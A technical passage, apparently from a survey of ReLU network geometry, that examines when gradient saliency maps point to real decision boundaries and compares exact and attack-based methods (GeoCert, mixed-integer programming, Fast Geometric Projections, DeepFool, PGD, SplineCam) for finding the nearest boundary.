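**The foot point can lie outside the home region.** The home region of (0.99, 1.04) contains a segment of the boundary, on the line x₁ + 4x₂ = 6, that ends at (1, 1.25). The perpendicular from the input meets this line just past that end, at the foot point (1.04, 1.24). There the network uses the next region's formula, 5 − 4x₂, which gives a margin of 0.04, so the class has not changed. The linear estimate r is slightly too small here and was too large at (0, 0), so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

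**A nearest point at a corner.** For the same input, the nearest boundary point is the end of the segment, where the boundary bends and has no single normal. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, use the standard substitute, the Clarke subdifferential, which is the set of all weighted averages of the gradients in the adjacent regions. At the corner (1, 1.25), it consists of the vectors (−a, −4) with a between 0 and 1. The shortest step from (0.99, 1.04) to the boundary is (0.01, 0.21), which points opposite to the vector with a about 0.19. Other inputs below the corner have the same nearest point but different values of a. When a single vector is needed, Duan and colleagues suggest the shortest one in the set, here (0, −4), which gives feature 1 no weight. This is a reasonable convention, but it cannot reproduce the direction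 of the shortest step, which depends on the input as well as the corner.

A corner is a single point, but it is the nearest boundary point for a whole wedge of inputs. The wedge has an opening of 14 degrees, equal to the angle by which the boundary bends, and a sharper bend gives a wider wedge. The wedge lies only on the side towards which the corner juts out. The corner at (−5, 2.75) juts away from class A, so a class A input near it has its nearest boundary point on one of the two flat pieces.

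At (2, 0) the gradient is zero, so the formula for p divides by zero and gives no direction to follow, although the boundary is only 1.25 away. This point is also the foot point of (0, 0). DeepFool moves to the foot point, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the class changes, so starting from (0, 0) it would get stuck after one step.

With more than two classes, the linear estimates can select the wrong rival class. Each rival has its own margin, foot point and linear estimate of the distance to its boundary. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al.) selects the rival with the smallest estimate, which is correct for a linear classifier but can fail for a ReLU network. Suppose the example network has a third class C, with a logit that is always 1.8 + x₁ below that of A. At (0, 0), A leads B by 2 and C by 1.8, and the linear estimates are also 2 and 1.8, so both the ranking of the logits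 and DeepFool's rule select C. The foot point for C, (−1.8, 0), is a real boundary point in the home region, where A and C tie at 3.8 and B has 0. But the boundary with B is closer, at distance 1.455, and the direction to it is 104 degrees away from the direction to the boundary with C.

This can easily happen with real images if several boundaries lie at similar distances. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, mostly in the first few directions, and the boundary points belonged to several rival classes. The search isn't guaranteed to find the closest point,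 so the distances are upper bounds. Still, if many boundary points are almost as close as the nearest one, a modest error in the linear estimates is enough to select the wrong segment or the wrong rival. That error is less serious for someone who only wants a short step to another class, since the second-nearest boundary would do nearly as well. It remains a problem for someone who wants to know which features the nearest boundary depends on, because perpendicular directions can give the features entirely different weights.

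### Does a failing gradient still describe a real boundary?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a saliency map is not always normal to a real boundary segment. They claim that when the closest segment lies outside the home region, the map is instead normal to the extension of some other segment. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*. They say that if no decision boundary crosses a region, the gradient there is orthogonal to an extension of a nearby boundary, so it always carries information about a particular boundary near the input.

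A failing map may not describe any real piece of the boundary, which is a much bigger problem than describing one that isn't the closest. In the example network, the three real segments have only two normals between them, (0, −4) and (−1, −4). The gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, 0), which is parallel to neither, and the phantom boundary x₁ = 2 does not extend any of the real segments.

In fully connected networks with one hidden layer and at least two features, the claim fails for almost all weights whenever there is a phantom boundary, not just for the convenient weights of the example. Suppose two regions have different activation patterns and nonzero gradients. Some neuron k is on in the first region and off in the second, or the other way around. The gradient of the region where it is on contains the term vₖuₖ, and the other gradient does not depend on uₖ. With the other weights held fixed,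 the two gradients are parallel only if uₖ lies on one particular line, and a line has zero volume in a space of two or more dimensions. So for almost all weights, the gradient in a region without a boundary segment of its own is not exactly normal to a segment anywhere else. (The two horizontal segments of the example network do share a normal, but only because its first two neurons have parallel weights that cancel exactly.) Deeper networks can be exceptions. For instance, if a layer has just one neuron, everything after it depends on a single number, and many regions will have parallel gradients.

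Both papers cite Fromherz and colleagues for the claim, but that work describes something different. Its algorithm projects an input onto the zero set of a region's affine margin, extended without limit, and then checks the class at the projection. If the class is the same as at the input, the projection must lie outside the region. The region may still contain a real piece of the boundary, as with (0.99, 1.04), or it may contain none, as with (0, 0). Both cases are consistent with the projection, so the algorithm returns "unknown". The algorithm extends the zero set of the region's own formula, and the extended part need not belong to a real segment somewhere else.

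Attacks that take many gradient steps usually beat the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the home region often lacks the closest boundary segment. This is good evidence that the gradient changes on the way to the boundary, but we would see the same result whether the first gradient was normal to the extension of a real segment or to no real segment.

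A weaker version of the claim holds. If a path leads from x to the nearest segment, the segment's normal is the gradient at x plus the jumps at the facets along the path. When the sum of these jumps is small compared with w, the gradient is nearly normal to the real segment, even though the segment is in another region. The path from (0, 0) has only one jump, (0, −4), but it is four times as long as the gradient. The size of the jumps therefore matters more than the number of facets between the input and the boundary. Training can influence this size, which is why Wang and colleagues expect better gradients from robust networks.

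The correction also affects the method that Black and colleagues then build, which averages gradients over many points near an input to collect information about its nearby boundaries. Some of those points can lie in regions that no boundary crosses, and their gradients may not be normal to any boundary, real or extended. The average therefore need not be an average of boundary normals. It still validly summarizes how the score changes around the input, and their experiments don't depend on the geometric interpretation.

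### Checking the foot point

Most of these failures are cheap to detect, because the linear formulas make a definite prediction that one more forward pass can test:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient for every rival, and choose the rival with the smallest linear estimate r. If a gradient is zero, that rival has no foot point, and its boundary needs another method.
2. Move from x to the foot point p, and then very slightly beyond it. At p itself the two classes should tie, so the small extra step is needed to see a change of class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen DeepFool's total perturbation, the sum of all its steps, by 2% for this reason.
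3. Run the network there, and compare both the class and the activation pattern with the prediction, which is that the class becomes the chosen rival and the pattern stays the same.

If both are as predicted, the gradient is normal to a real boundary segment at distance r. The points between x and p don't need checking, because the home region is convex and so contains the whole line between them. At (0, 0), both comparisons fail because the class at the foot point is still A and the pattern has changed from on, off, off to on, on, off.

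The activation pattern is worth checking as well as the class, because it shows whether the step to the foot point has left the home region. In the one-feature network with its boundary at t = 2, the step from t = 0.5 to the foot point t = 3 changes the class, so the gradient would pass a check of the class alone, but the pattern changes too. In such a case, we know only that the boundary lies somewhere between x and the foot point, so its distance is at most r. With more features, the normal at the crossing could be quite different from w. However, a changed pattern with a correct class is not always a failure, since a neuron can switch without affecting the margin. Comparing the margin's gradient at the two points takes one more backward pass and will usually separate the harmless switches from the others.

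When the check fails, a natural next step is to search along the gradient direction for the actual change of class. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared this search with the linear estimate in a 12-layer network that separated ships from planes. The network's activation functions were smooth, so it had no linear regions and the figures do not carry over directly to ReLU networks. The linear estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. The search found a boundary point that was, on average, 1.06 times as far away as the nearest one. For 7% of the images, however, the line left the range of valid pixel values before it reached any boundary. The search would also fail at (0, 0) in the example network, because the class is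 A along the entire line.

A gradient can be good enough to find a short path to another class and still weight the features differently from the boundary's normal, so a successful search is better evidence about the distance to the boundary than about the saliency map. If the boundary were flat, a crossing 6% farther away than the nearest point would correspond to an angle of about 19 degrees between the gradient and the normal. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured the angles directly and found that they tended to grow with the distance to the boundary. They found the nearest points with a numerical search that could not guarantee the optimum, though several different optimisers almost always agreed.

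Passing the check does not prove that the foot point is the nearest boundary point. The input (−5.1, 1.5) passes, and so does t = 0.1 in the network whose nearest boundary lies in the opposite direction. In the three-class network, (0, 0) passes with rival C even though the boundary with B is closer. A pass gives an upper bound, r, on the distance to the nearest boundary, and the distance d to the nearest facet gives a lower bound. At t = 0.1, the upper bound is 2.9, the lower bound is 0.1, and the true distance is 0.4. Closing the gap between the bounds requires searching the regions beyond the facets.

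## How is the true nearest boundary found?

Finding the nearest boundary point within a single region is easy. The boundary there is a flat piece bounded by linear inequalities, so standard solvers can find its nearest point quickly with a quadratic program. Searching every region is hard because n hidden neurons can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, each with its own region. An exact search must rule out a closer boundary point in every region that comes closer to the input than the point it returns, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid searching the rest.

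### Why the problem is hard

Jordan and colleagues note that computing the distance to the boundary is NP-complete if distance means the largest change to any single feature (the ℓ∞ distance). In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows where the difficulty comes from, using a construction that starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause is a classic NP-complete problem.

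The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four neurons for each clause. Three of the neurons add 1/3 to the output for each part of the clause that is true, and the fourth subtracts anything the clause contributes beyond 1/3. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is therefore one third of the number of satisfied clauses. Soltanalian proves that intermediate values never give a higher output than rounding them to 0 or 1. With N clauses, the output can thus exceed N/3 − 1/6 only if the formula can be satisfied. If the class changes at that value, there is a boundary within ℓ∞ distance 1/2 of the input (½, …, ½) exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to find the nearest boundary would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

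Soltanalian shows that the problem can remain hard even when noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ is added to every one of these networks' carefully matched weights. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, every exact method takes longer than polynomial time, on average over the noise, for at least some starting networks. This is still a worst-case result about the starting network, and it doesn't show that trained networks are typically hard. In practice, the computation needed also grows quickly for trained networks, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) concludes that complete verification is infeasible for real-time use on networks of an interesting size.

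### Mixed-integer programming

A general approach is to hand the whole problem to an optimisation solver. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output y equals ReLU(z) exactly when there is a number a, either 0 or 1, such that

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These inequalities force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver minimises the distance from the input subject to these constraints and a margin of at most zero. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) solves one such program per rival class and takes the smallest distance. Using the ℓ∞ distance gives a mixed-integer linear program, while the Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic.

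Solvers use branch-and-bound to avoid trying every pattern. They first let each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the distance. If this bound exceeds the distance of a boundary point already found, they discard the branch. Otherwise they fix one of the variables at 0 or 1 and repeat. In the example network, the margin never falls below 1 while the third neuron is off, so a solver that has proved this can discard four of the eight patterns at once.

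### GeoCert

The algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, called GeoCert, explores the regions themselves, working outwards from the input. It keeps a priority queue, a list sorted by distance, of the facets and boundary pieces it has found so far:

1. Put all the facets of the home region in the queue, along with any piece of the decision boundary inside it.
2. Remove the closest item. If it is a piece of the decision boundary, stop.
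3. If it is a facet, open the region on its other side, unless that region is already open, and add the new region's facets and boundary pieces to the queue. Return to step 2.

Starting from (0, 0) in the example network, the queue contains the facets on x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, both at distance 1, and the facet on x₁ = −5 at distance 5. The search then runs as follows, with the order of ties chosen arbitrarily:

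| Item removed | Distance | Region opened | New items in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| facet x₁ = 1, below x₂ = 1 | 1 | x₁ > 1, x₂ < 1 | facet x₂ = 1, right of x₁ = 1, at 1.414 |
| facet x₂ = 1, between x₁ = −5 and 1 | 1 | −5 < x₁ < 1, x₂ > 1 | boundary x₁ + 4x₂ = 6 at 1.455; facet x₁ = 1, above x₂ = 1, at 1.414; facet x₁ = −5, above x₂ = 1, at 5.099 |
| facet x₂ = 1, right of x₁ = 1 | 1.414 | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1 | boundary x₂ = 1.25 at 1.601 |
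| facet x₁ = 1, above x₂ = 1 | 1.414 | none, both sides are open | none |
| boundary x₁ + 4x₂ = 6 | 1.455 | none, the search stops | none |

The phantom boundary x₁ = 2 never enters the queue, because GeoCert measures distances to actual pieces and not to their extensions. This takes a lot of computation, since each facet requires solving a quadratic program. For instance, the line x₂ = 1 is at distance 1, but the part of it to the right of x₁ = 1 is at distance 1.414.

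The first boundary piece removed from the queue is the nearest one. Suppose a closer boundary point existed in a region not yet open. The straight line from the input to that point would have to leave the open regions through a facet still in the queue. This facet would be closer than the boundary piece, so GeoCert would have removed it first. By the same argument, the distance of the latest item removed is always a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, so a user who runs out of time can stop early and still have a guarantee.

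Plain GeoCert has to open every region that the final ball reaches. To open fewer regions, Jordan and colleagues rank each facet by its distance plus a lower bound on the remaining distance to the boundary. This bound is the margin on the facet divided by L, an upper limit on how fast the margin can change. In the example network, L is √17. The ranking values of the two facets that meet the corner (1, 1) then rise from 1.414 to about 1.66 and 1.60. This puts both facets behind the nearest boundary piece in the ranking, so the search never opens the region with x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 1.

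Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 MNIST images with two small networks that distinguish ones from sevens. For the network with 70 hidden neurons, the average Euclidean distance to the nearest boundary was 1.555, and GeoCert took 4.8 seconds per image against 4.0 for mixed-integer programming. For the network with 40 neurons, GeoCert took 21.9 seconds against 5.8. GeoCert was slower in both cases, and a smaller network can evidently take longer to search. GeoCert's advantage is that it provides a lower bound on the distance before the search finishes. With a five-minute limit on a 60-neuron network, it reached higher bounds than mixed-integer programming on every image tried. This comparison slightly favors GeoCert because mixed-integer programming was tested only at radii that double each time, such as 1, 2 and 4, so it could not have reported a bound of 2.25 even if it could prove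 one.

### Fast Geometric Projections

Fromherz and colleagues avoid quadratic programs altogether. Their algorithm, Fast Geometric Projections, takes an input and a radius and checks whether the class can change within that radius. It keeps a queue of regions, starting with the home region, and treats each one like this:

1. Compute the foot point of the input on the zero set of the region's affine margin, extended without limit. If it lies within the radius, run the network there. If the class differs or the two classes tie, the answer is "not robust". If the class is unchanged, the answer is "unknown".
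2. If no such foot point lies within the radius, compute the distance from the input to each neuron's extended hyperplane. For every hyperplane within the radius, add to the queue the region in which that neuron is flipped.
3. If the queue is empty, the answer is "robust".

Computing each distance takes only a gradient and a dot product, and a graphics processor can do this for many regions at once. An extended hyperplane is never farther away than the facet it contains, so the algorithm may visit extra regions, but it can't miss any that it needs. If the class changed at some point within the radius, the straight line from the input to that point would cross a chain of facets that are also within the radius. The search would follow this chain, meet the boundary and return an answer other than "robust".

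With a search radius of 1.5 around (0, 0), the phantom boundary is outside the radius, at distance 2. The algorithm queues the regions across x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The region across x₁ = 1 has a constant margin of 1, so it contains no boundary. In the region across x₂ = 1, the foot point is (0.35, 1.41), at distance 1.455. This point is exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm returns "not robust". With a radius of 2.1, the phantom boundary is within the radius when the algorithm examines the first region. Its foot point (2, 0) is in class A, so the basic version stops with "unknown".

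The authors also propose a full-queue variant, which notes an inconclusive foot point but carries on with the other regions. It returns "unknown" only if it finds no change of class by the end. For (0, 0), with regions taken in the order they joined the queue, the two versions give these answers:

| Radius | Basic version | Full-queue variant | Is there a boundary within the radius? |
|---|---|---|---|
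| below 1.25 | robust | robust | no |
| 1.25 to 1.455 | unknown | unknown | no |
| 1.455 to 2 | not robust | not robust | yes |
| above 2 | unknown | not robust | yes |

For radii between 1.25 and 1.455, the problem comes from the region with x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 1. The ball doesn't reach this region until its radius is 1.414, but the algorithm visits the region earlier because the extended line x₂ = 1 is at distance 1. The boundary there lies on x₂ = 1.25, and its extension has the foot point (0, 1.25), which is in class A. The full-queue variant can't resolve this case because there is no change of class to find. Another variant processes constraints from nearest to farthest and returns a lower bound on the distance. For the same reason, it would stop at 1.25 here instead of 1.455.

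The algorithm also works with the ℓ∞ distance, but less well. Several points on a hyperplane can then be equally close to the input, and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. In the example network, the nearest boundary is at ℓ∞ distance 1.25, and one of the nearest points is (1.1, 1.25). Projecting onto the line x₂ = 1.25 could also give (0, 1.25), where the class is unchanged. Fromherz and colleagues report more inconclusive answers with this distance.

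### How the exact searches compare

Fromherz and colleagues ran all three methods on 100 test images with a Euclidean radius of 0.25 and a limit of 120 seconds per image. The networks below were adversarially trained on MNIST, meaning that some of their training images had been altered to be misclassified. The times are medians, and those for Fast Geometric Projections are for the full-queue variant.

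| Hidden layers | Fast Geometric Projections | GeoCert | Mixed-integer programming | "Unknown", basic | "Unknown", full queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 neurons (mnist20x3) | 0.012 s | 10.99 s | 97.02 s | 7 | 4 |
| 6 of 20 neurons | 0.174 s | 78.93 s | over 120 s | 8 | 5 |
| 9 of 20 neurons | 7.389 s | over 120 s | over 120 s | 16 | 3 |
| 3 of 40 neurons | 6.712 s | over 120 s | over 120 s | 9 | 3 |

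On mnist20x3, Fast Geometric Projections found 87 images robust and 8 not robust, returned "unknown" for 4, and timed out on 1. The difference in speed is so large that it probably doesn't depend on details of the setup, but the methods were doing slightly different jobs. GeoCert is built to find the exact distance, whereas Fast Geometric Projections only has to check one radius and can return "unknown". GeoCert also beat mixed-integer programming here, the reverse of what Jordan and colleagues found. The small fixed radius may explain this, since GeoCert's running time depends on the regions near the input, while a mixed-integer program includes the whole network.

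Even the fastest method ran out of time on 37 of the 100 images when the network had nine layers of 20 neurons, or three of 40. Networks trained to keep facets away from the training images are much easier. On one with 20 layers of 100 neurons, trained on pictures of clothing with the penalty of Croce and colleagues, the method took a median of 0.057 seconds and never ran out of time.

The "unknown" counts don't measure how many images have gradients that point to a phantom boundary. An inconclusive foot point can come from any region the search visits, as it does for (0, 0) at radius 1.3, but the saliency map describes only the home region. The gradient can also be wrong when the answer is conclusive. At radius 1.5, the algorithm finds the true boundary from (0, 0), where the saliency map is 76 degrees off. Most of the test images had no boundary within 0.25, so their gradients could be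 wrong about a boundary farther away without affecting the count. The full-queue variant lowers the count by finding boundaries elsewhere, which doesn't change the gradient at the input.

### Exact methods since 2025

More recent work mostly builds on the same searches. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes state-of-the-art complete verifiers as forms of branch-and-bound. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explores regions by "adjacent polytope marching", which flips one neuron at a time, as Fast Geometric Projections does. It argues that this avoids listing all the exponentially many activation patterns, many of which rarely or never occur. However, the counts of Gaines and Bi show that there can still be too many regions to explore, even among those that do occur.

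Duan and colleagues' method can stop early with a partial answer. They compute upper and lower bounds on the margin, which give one set of inputs that is certainly beyond the boundary and a larger set that might be. They then refine the regions where the bounds differ most. However, they use the linear estimate for the distance to the boundary within a region, and that estimate fails at (0, 0).

### Attacks as a search method

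For networks with millions of neurons, researchers use adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that search for a small change to the input that alters its class. If an attack finds an input in another class, a boundary must lie between it and the original input, so the distance between the two inputs is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary. If the attack finds no such input, there may still be a boundary nearby.

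Wang and colleagues combine three attacks and keep the closest point any of them finds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the input back into a ball of fixed radius whenever it leaves. Running it with increasing radii gives a rough distance to the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) minimises a weighted sum of the distance and the margin, so it can keep shrinking a change that already succeeds. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

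All three attacks depend on gradients, which is a weakness when the gradient itself is being tested. For the input (0, 0) in the example network, such an attack gets stuck in class A, as DeepFool does, unless it starts from a random point above x₂ = 1.

Wang and colleagues applied the search to ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, trained either in the standard way or adversarially. The adversarial versions differ in the kind and size of change allowed during training:

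| Data and training | Average distance, PGD alone | With CW added | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.412 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (Euclidean, 0.5) | 1.288 | 1.096 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.549 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial (Euclidean, 3.0) | 2.870 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 2.385 | 2.058 | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial (ℓ∞, 8/255) | 2.378 | 1.949 | 99.1% |

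Adding AutoPGD changed none of these figures. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, adding CW cut the average apparent distance to the boundary from 0.412 to 0.120. The smallest PGD radius for that network was 0.2, so PGD alone was probably too coarse to find the closest boundary points.

The 72.1% success rate on ImageNet mostly reflects how far Wang and colleagues searched. Their largest radius for the standard network was 1.1, and they found no change of class for 27.9% of the images. For those images, the program returns the last point PGD reached, which is still in the original class and not known to be near any boundary. This matters because they go on to compute explanations at the returned points. The average of 0.548 is also not a reliable estimate of the typical distance to the boundary, because the search found no boundary for more than a quarter of the images.

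Jordan and colleagues measured how loose such upper bounds are on small MNIST networks, where GeoCert gives the exact distance. The exact distances were on average 31.6% smaller than those from CW, so the attack overestimated the distance by nearly half. For a ResNet50, no exact distance is available, and the error could be smaller or larger. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) likewise treats distances from attacks as upper bounds. A certified lower bound would show how large the error could be, but the fast methods for computing one can give very loose bounds. Fromherz and colleagues found that on one network with three layers of 1,000 neurons, a popular method typically gave a bound about 4% as large as the one their own search reached in 60 seconds.

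### Exact maps of a two-dimensional slice

Exact results are possible for large networks if the search is confined to a plane. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) starts with a polygon in a plane through the input space, often the plane defined by three images. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a line in this plane. SplineCam computes where these lines cross and traces the closed loops between the crossings, which bound the first layer's regions. Within each region, the second layer's neurons also switch along straight lines, so the same procedure divides the region further, and so on through the layers. Treating the margin as one last neuron gives the exact decision boundary within the polygon.

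The running time depends heavily on the architecture. For a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves an efficient extension to slices of more than two dimensions to future work.

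The example network has only two inputs, so its slice is the whole input space, and SplineCam would find all six regions and the true nearest boundary. For an image, the nearest boundary point almost certainly lies outside any plane chosen in advance. The distance to the closest boundary within the slice is then only an upper bound on the true distance, as is the distance found by an attack, and a slice may contain no boundary at all. A plane through the input, its foot point and a boundary point found by an attack is more informative. It contains the whole line along the gradient, so it shows exactly where, if anywhere, that line crosses the boundary, and whether the boundary passes closer to the input elsewhere in the plane.

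## How far does the linear description hold around real inputs?

A saliency map is exact up to the nearest facet, but it can remain a good approximation well beyond it. How far depends on how the gradient changes at each facet. If the changes are small and point in unrelated directions, a path can cross many facets while the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. The distance to the nearest facet and the distance over which the gradient stays useful are therefore separate quantities, and we can calculate both for networks with random weights. For trained networks, there is less evidence, and it is less direct.

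### The distance to the nearest facet

In a fully connected network with random Gaussian weights and no biases, a neuron's pre-activation at an input x is u·x, where u is the gradient of the pre-activation with respect to x. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) shows that the gradient of such a network's output has a uniformly random direction, and the same argument applies to each hidden neuron. If x has d features and length √d (for MNIST images, d is 784 and the length is 28), the distance from x to a neuron's hyperplane, |u·x|/‖u‖, therefore behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, with a median of 0.67.

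The nearest of many hyperplanes is much closer than a typical one. The density of this distribution at zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so if we treat the N hidden neurons as independent, the smallest distance averages about 1/(0.8N) = 1.25/N. With 1,000 neurons this is 0.00125, for an input of length 28. In deep networks at initialisation, the average smallest distance also scales inversely with the number of neurons.

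Along a fixed line, the first facet is usually much farther away than the nearest facet in any direction, because in high dimensions a line is nearly parallel to most of the hyperplanes. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, calculate how many facets a segment between two inputs crosses. The Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of zeros of a random function from two ingredients, the probability density of the value zero at each point and the average steepness of the function there. Özkan and Hirsch hold the earlier layers fixed, which makes each pre-activation in the next layer Gaussian and affine on every piece of the segment. They apply the formula piece by piece and add up the results. As the biases shrink to zero, their leading term for a layer of n neurons becomes

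n·θ/π

where θ is the angle between the two inputs as seen from the origin. In the first layer the reason is easy to see. A neuron's hyperplane passes through the origin, and a random one separates the two inputs with probability θ/π.

A short step of length t at right angles to x has θ ≈ t/28, so it crosses about one facet every 88/N units. This spacing is about 70 times the distance to the nearest facet. An explanation that depends on the exact activation pattern is therefore very sensitive to a worst-case small change to the image, but much less sensitive to a typical one.

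The full formula, which includes biases, is accurate for networks of ordinary size. For a single input feature between −1 and 1 and one hidden layer of 64 neurons, it predicts 33 linear pieces on average, and simulations gave 33.08. For two such layers, it predicts 54.33, and simulations gave 53.92. Özkan and Hirsch note that Hanin and Rolnick had already shown that the expected number of regions along a fixed path grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

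### What training does to the facets

Özkan and Hirsch also counted facet crossings on real data before and after training. They used a data set of 569 breast tumours, each described by 30 measurements and labelled malignant or benign. Their main network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and reached 97.0% test accuracy. They repeated the experiment for ten divisions of the data, with five initialisations for each division. Before training, a segment between two malignant cases crossed 46.5 facets on average (47.1 predicted), and a segment between a malignant and a benign case crossed 70.6 (71.0 predicted).

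Training reduced the number of crossings between malignant cases by 24.1% and between benign cases by 22.5%, but raised the number between cases of different classes by 18.6%. Each of these three changes had the same sign in all 50 runs. Between random points unrelated to the data, the number fell by only 4.3%. In a network with a third hidden layer, the last layer changed most, with 48.5% fewer crossings between malignant cases and 30.5% more between the classes. Nearly every crossing changed the gradient. The number of bends in the output equalled the number of neuron switches in all but six of 159,100 measurements, and in those six the bend was too slight for the test to detect.

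After training, a path from one class to the other crosses about 84 facets in a network with only 128 hidden neurons. Özkan and Hirsch relate this to work by Humayun and colleagues, who found that linear regions move away from the data and towards the decision boundary late in training. If this holds generally, training makes the gradient more stable among similar inputs but less stable on the way to another class, where a saliency map would need it to be stable to describe the boundary. But a segment between two patients is much longer than the shortest path to the boundary, and the study covers one data set with 30 features and doesn't measure the distance to the nearest facet.

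Region sizes also depend on the training objective. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared ordinary classifiers with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, for example by giving two altered copies of an image similar representations. They used SplineCam to find all the regions in a plane through three images from different classes:

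| Data and training method | Regions in the slice | Mean area | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, classifier | 12,817 | 0.116 | 88.0% |
| MNIST, SimCLR (self-supervised) | 4,297 | 0.336 | 83.5% |
| MNIST, SimSiam (self-supervised) | 3,653 | 0.399 | 79.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, classifier | 78,178 | 0.024 | 80.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, SimCLR | 8,080 | 0.214 | 75.7% |

A square with the mean area would have sides of 0.34 for the MNIST classifier and 0.58 for SimCLR. These lengths overstate how far an image can move before it leaves its region, because a region that looks wide in a two-dimensional slice can be very thin in some of the other 782 directions. One exception to the pattern is MoCo, another self-supervised method, which had 8,731 regions on MNIST, more than the 7,365 of a network trained on labels with a different loss. The regions are those of the encoder alone, without a final classification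 layer, so their areas can't be compared with distances to a decision boundary.

### How much farther away is the decision boundary?

MNIST allows a rough comparison of the Euclidean distances to the nearest facet and to the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 500 and 150 neurons. DeepFool changed an image's class with a perturbation that averaged 11% of the image's length, or about 3.1 for an image of length 28. With 650 random neurons, the nearest facet would be about 0.002 away, so the boundary is roughly 1,600 times as far. The path from the image to the boundary would cross about 23 facets, according to the formula for crossings.

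This comparison combines a distance measured in a trained network with facets calculated for random weights, and the measured distance is only an upper bound. The order of magnitude is still informative, because the calculated ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand for the nearest facet to typically be as far away as the boundary. The result also agrees with the very low counts Croce and colleagues found under ordinary training.

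Classifiers for larger photographs have closer decision boundaries but many more neurons. For GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's norm. A path of that length would still cross about 600 facets in a random network with a million neurons.

### Why many crossings can matter little

With one hidden layer, the gradient is a weighted sum of the normals of the neurons that are on. Random normals in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of the gradients at two inputs depends almost entirely on the neurons that are on at both. Half of the neurons are on at each input, and a fraction 1/2 − θ/(2π) are on at both. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives the angle φ between the two gradients:

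cos φ = 1 − θ/π

This formula does not depend on the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of facets on the path but halves the squared length of each jump in the gradient, so the squared lengths of perpendicular jumps add up to the same total. A network can therefore have a facet extremely close to every input and still have a gradient that hardly changes over a much larger distance.

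The output of a random network is itself a random combination of features, so the linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary also has a median of 0.67. For an MNIST image, this corresponds to θ ≈ 0.024. If the hidden layer has 10,000 neurons, the path to the foot point crosses about 77 facets, and the gradient turns by about 7 degrees. At the measured distance of 11% of the image's length, the formula gives a turn of 15 degrees. Each further hidden layer multiplies the cosine of this angle by a similar factor, so two hidden layers would give about 21 degrees.

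The example network behaves so differently because it has only three neurons, so no other jumps average out the large one at x₂ = 1. Large trained networks have many neurons, but their jumps may not be independent. Training could make a group of neurons switch off together as an input approaches another class, and their jumps would then add up instead of averaging out. This would have to be tested on trained networks, because the formula applies only to random weights.

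### How many steps does DeepFool need?

DeepFool gives some evidence of how far the linear description holds in trained networks, because each of its steps moves to the foot point given by the linear formulas. For two classes, this is a version of Newton's method for finding a zero of the margin. If the margin were affine all the way to the boundary, one step and the final 2% extension would be enough to cross it.

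In the example network, the first step from (0.99, 1.04) leads to (1.04, 1.24), where the margin is still 0.04. The gradient there is (0, −4), so the second step raises x₂ by 0.01 and reaches the boundary at (1.04, 1.25). The total distance is 0.216, while the nearest boundary point is 0.210 away.

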